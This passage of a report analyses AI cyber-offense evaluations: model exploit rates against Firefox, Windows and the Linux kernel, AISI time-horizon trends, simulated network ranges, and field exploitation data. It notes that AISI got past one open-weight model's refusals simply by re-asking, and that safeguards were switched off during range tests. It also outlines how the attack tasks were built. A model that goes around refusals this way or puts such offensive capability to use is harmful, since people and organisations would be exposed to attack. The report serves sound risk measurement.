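Each figure in the table comes from the best of three attempts. The researchers also ran 50 attempts per Firefox flaw to measure how reliably three of the models could cause a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on one each. An attacker using Mythos Preview would therefore need few retries for many of the crashes.

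The Firefox test targeted the JavaScript engine running on its own. Attacks on browsers often start by taking over the engine, but the attacker still has to get past the browser's other protections, so success in this test was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

The Windows test was harder in one way: Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to compare the compiled programs before and after each patch, using an automatic reconstruction of the code. All 21 flaws could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, and all dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview's eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts, building the separate pieces of an exploit but failing to join them.

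Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those, and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Organisations that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider doing so.

Anthropic tested its own models, and the samples were small. The Wilson interval is 25% to 66% for Mythos Preview's 8 of 18 and 21% to 59% for its 8 of 21. The evidence for a gap between the models is stronger on Windows than on Firefox. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were equally able, the Windows split of eight to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The Firefox split of eight to two would occur 3% to 11% of the time, depending on how many flaws both models exploited. Mythos Preview also led clearly on the two academic benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain the Firefox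 result either.

### Exploit times and patching times

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours, far less than the median patch gap of 19 days. On Windows, Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before Autopatch delivered the update to any device.

Attackers used to need much longer. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

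The laboratory times are best cases, however. For each Firefox flaw, Xiao and colleagues took the fastest of three times to reach a crash and added the fastest of three times to get from crash to exploit, even if these came from different runs. Finishing eight exploits in 12 hours also requires working on all 18 flaws at once, because nobody knows in advance which can be exploited, and the test produced no exploit for the other ten. An attacker must then find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the test covered. Even if the true times were ten times as long, the first Firefox exploit would be finished within half a day and the last within about five days, still well inside the 19-day gap.

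### An open-weight model against Firefox and Chrome

Most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, but anyone can download and run GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own. It is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that it is six to seven months behind the best closed models.

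In October 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3 on complete browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks on six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each release, the model received a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the release date. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model was first told to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. It then chose the flaws and the method of attack without further help. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

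GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six releases, at about $1,000 in computing costs each. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Firefox now ships weekly updates, which still leaves enough time for such an attack if a fix becomes public early in the week.

GLM 5.3 succeeded on all six Firefox releases, but it was free to pick the most promising fixes and ignore the rest, as a real attacker would be, so the result doesn't show that it can exploit every Firefox flaw. The six results are also not independent, because three of the releases were small updates to the other three (156.0.1 followed 156.0, for instance) and all the attacks on the most recent versions relied on an additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Repeating the test on later versions would show how much of the success depended on it.

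The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. Someone starting from nothing would have to do some of that work, though each further attack would then cost little.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, but the failure is evidence that the Firefox result doesn't automatically carry over to other browsers.

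### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

The largest number of exploits comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, its *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system of agents that searches the Linux kernel for unknown flaws, tests whether they are real and exploitable, and writes patches. One run with an unreleased model produced patches for 948 distinct flaws, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports working exploits for all 948. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

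The count of 948 root exploits can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the Linux kernel contained. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities, but dividing 948 by 1,724 wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because some of the 1,724 may be duplicates of the same flaw. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of the 948 in public, so not all of them were new discoveries.

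The agents in this run could also concentrate on the flaws that looked most promising, whereas ExploitGym gave GPT-5.5 a fixed set of 193 kernel flaws, of which the model exploited 22. The Linux result shows how many exploits a well-funded laboratory can now produce in one run, but not how often the same system would succeed on a flaw someone else chose.

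## Capture-the-flag trends, simulated networks and attacks in the wild

### Solve rates since 2022

ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared only in 2026, so they can't show how fast agents have improved since GPT-4. CTF exercises give a longer record because AISI has results for models released since late 2022. AISI grades its tasks by the security experience they need. Apprentice tasks suit someone with roughly one to three years, and expert tasks need ten years or more.

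AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a 50% success rate on apprentice tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. No model completed an expert task until April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The apprentice and expert results don't form a single trend, because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on expert tasks and only 2.5 million on apprentice tasks.

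Small differences between the top models mean little here too. The website gentic.news reports AISI scores on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores, 68.6% and 73%.

Cybench is a public test whose tasks were recent in 2024 and come from four professional-level competitions. By June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it. A test can saturate below 100% because a faulty task may be impossible to solve except by luck. Early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 relied on several saturated tests, which is one reason some people thought the two models were equally good.

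### Time horizons

A solve rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so it is difficult to extend a trend once the easy ones run out. Time horizons partly get round this by measuring difficulty in human working time. AISI's earlier estimates used a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If a human expert needs time t for a task, the model's chance of solving it is

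1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply success falls off. Researchers choose the values of h and b that best fit the model's results. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/b). With b = 1, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon and gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily finish some that take people a long time, so Sonnet 4.5 might not be able to do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes.

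In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9 over one year, and from 8 to about 34 over two years.

Progress may have sped up less between November and February than the drop in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 suggests. The eight-month figure comes from a published trend that starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. Leaving out the slower early period would by itself shorten the doubling time.

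Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI has six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the 4.7-month pace, but Mythos Preview arrived a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest cyber model at the time, so this comparison exaggerates the jump, but probably not enough to account for the whole difference.

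No one can say precisely how far the new models are above the trend. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and if a model never fails on the longest tasks, we can't tell at what task length its success rate would drop to 80%. Six tasks are also a small sample. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its whole suite, has only a few such timings for the six longest tasks, and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

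The token limit lowers the estimate. It probably also reduces the measured growth, because newer models gain the most from extra tokens. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

The doubling time up to February is more robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's results for software tasks, which test a broader skill, imply 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, which also measures cyber time horizons, estimates 5.7 months. Because the groups used different tasks, their agreement on roughly four to six months is decent evidence that the growth isn't specific to AISI's test suite.

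### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which allows comparisons when no single test covers every model. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). An early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, and some published comparisons used that version instead of the stronger one that Anthropic released in April.

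The index includes OpenAI's scores on CVE-Bench, which has grading problems, and it mixes single-attempt results with scores that allow up to 16 attempts. Even so, the wide interval for Mythos Preview excludes zero, and the model also broke AISI's separate time-horizon trend.

Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploit development. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in discovering vulnerabilities. It knew of no test of discovery on source code that models had not already saturated. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was then funding Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, with up to $100 million in model use, and more searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited library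 for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

### The lag of open-weight models

A developer can restrict a closed model or monitor its users, but it can't recall an open-weight model after release. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards.

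AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On CTF-style tasks, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network comparison because it has few simulated networks to test on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the later GLM 5.3, which overlaps with AISI's range.

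The closed models that GLM 5.2 matched all came out before the jump in April 2026. If the lag stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. A network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused CTF tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

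### Simulated company networks

AISI has also tested agents on cyber ranges, where an attack takes many steps on several machines and one failure can end it. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a network that includes industrial equipment. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

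In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed the simulated network The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On a second network, Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the office part. A newer version of the model later completed both.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | not completed | – |
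| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the third range, Zero Energy, which has much stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It represents a company doing sensitive research, and the agent has to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

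GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the twelfth was lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 of 12 is 76% to 100%, but the runs all attacked the same network, so the interval doesn't estimate the share of well-protected networks that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over.

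GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents also built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments on services they couldn't break into at first, behavior AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

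Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* that one of the test's limits was a misconfigured router, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The runs therefore don't show that the models could have got in from outside.

The lack of human defenders may matter even more. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no security team watched for alarms or responded to them. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a competent team plenty of time to notice the attack. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and one group of Windows protections, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

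These conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run company, but they don't explain why Sol failed where both Astra models succeeded every time. GPT-6 Astra also outperformed Sol on CyScenarioBench, another test of complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for Sol. Mythos Preview had scored 29% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0%, in results that Epoch AI collected.

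### What attackers have exploited

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 67%, from about 10.6 to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports growth of almost 100%, presumably because it compares different periods.

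Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws into exploits, and less to new zero-days. For example, an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its publication. Five more groups followed within a week.

Google's count includes exploited flaws whether or not the attackers used AI, so it can't be used to measure how much of the rise AI caused. Disclosures also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers more flaws to choose from. The count covers only exploitation that somebody noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group gave the same warning about its 2025 zero-day figures, which may change as past incidents come to light.

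The security company VulnCheck measured how often attackers exploit the flaws that AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%) by the middle of 2026, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those.

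According to The Next Web, Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". His data contradict the claim that AI-found flaws had already caused a wave of attacks, but they provide little evidence about AI-written exploits, because VulnCheck classified flaws by who found them. A human-discovered flaw that an attacker exploited with an agent wouldn't be among the 14. The flaws found in May and June had also had little time to attract attackers. They may be more dangerous than average, since *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that AI-discovered flaws more often let attackers run code remotely.

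The two organisations also have different standards for what counts as exploited, so dividing one's count by the other's total would be meaningless. VulnCheck logged 495 exploited vulnerabilities in six months, and Google counted 141 in eight months.

Most direct evidence that attackers use AI to write exploits comes from individual cases. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed a login check in a popular administration tool, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably prevented it from working as planned.

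In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but it gave no count. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used no new kinds of weakness. They combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

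### Why high test scores and few observed exploits can both be right

A laboratory test measures how often an attempt succeeds. Field data depend on how many flaws attackers try to exploit and how many of their successes anyone detects. As a rough model,

share of flaws with observed exploitation = a × s × d,

where a is the share of flaws that attackers try to exploit, s is their success rate on those flaws, and d is the share of the successfully exploited flaws that investigators identify. Suppose attackers try 3% of flaws, succeed on 60% of them, and investigators detect 70% of the successes. The observed share is 1.3%. It is also 1.3% if attackers try 12% and succeed on only 15%. These inputs are invented, but they show that VulnCheck's figure is compatible with very different levels of skill.

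There are good reasons to expect that a was small in early 2026. VulnCheck's data end in June, when Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations and GLM 5.3 didn't yet exist. Many attackers also don't need a new exploit. A criminal who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to spend $1,000 on attacking a browser. When models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

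A high exploitation rate doesn't predict how many organisations will suffer a breach. One exploit for a common product can affect thousands of organisations that patch slowly. OpenAI's agents wrote 948 exploits for the Linux kernel, but OpenAI used them to produce patches, and a flaw that everyone patches before attackers learn of it leads to no breaches.
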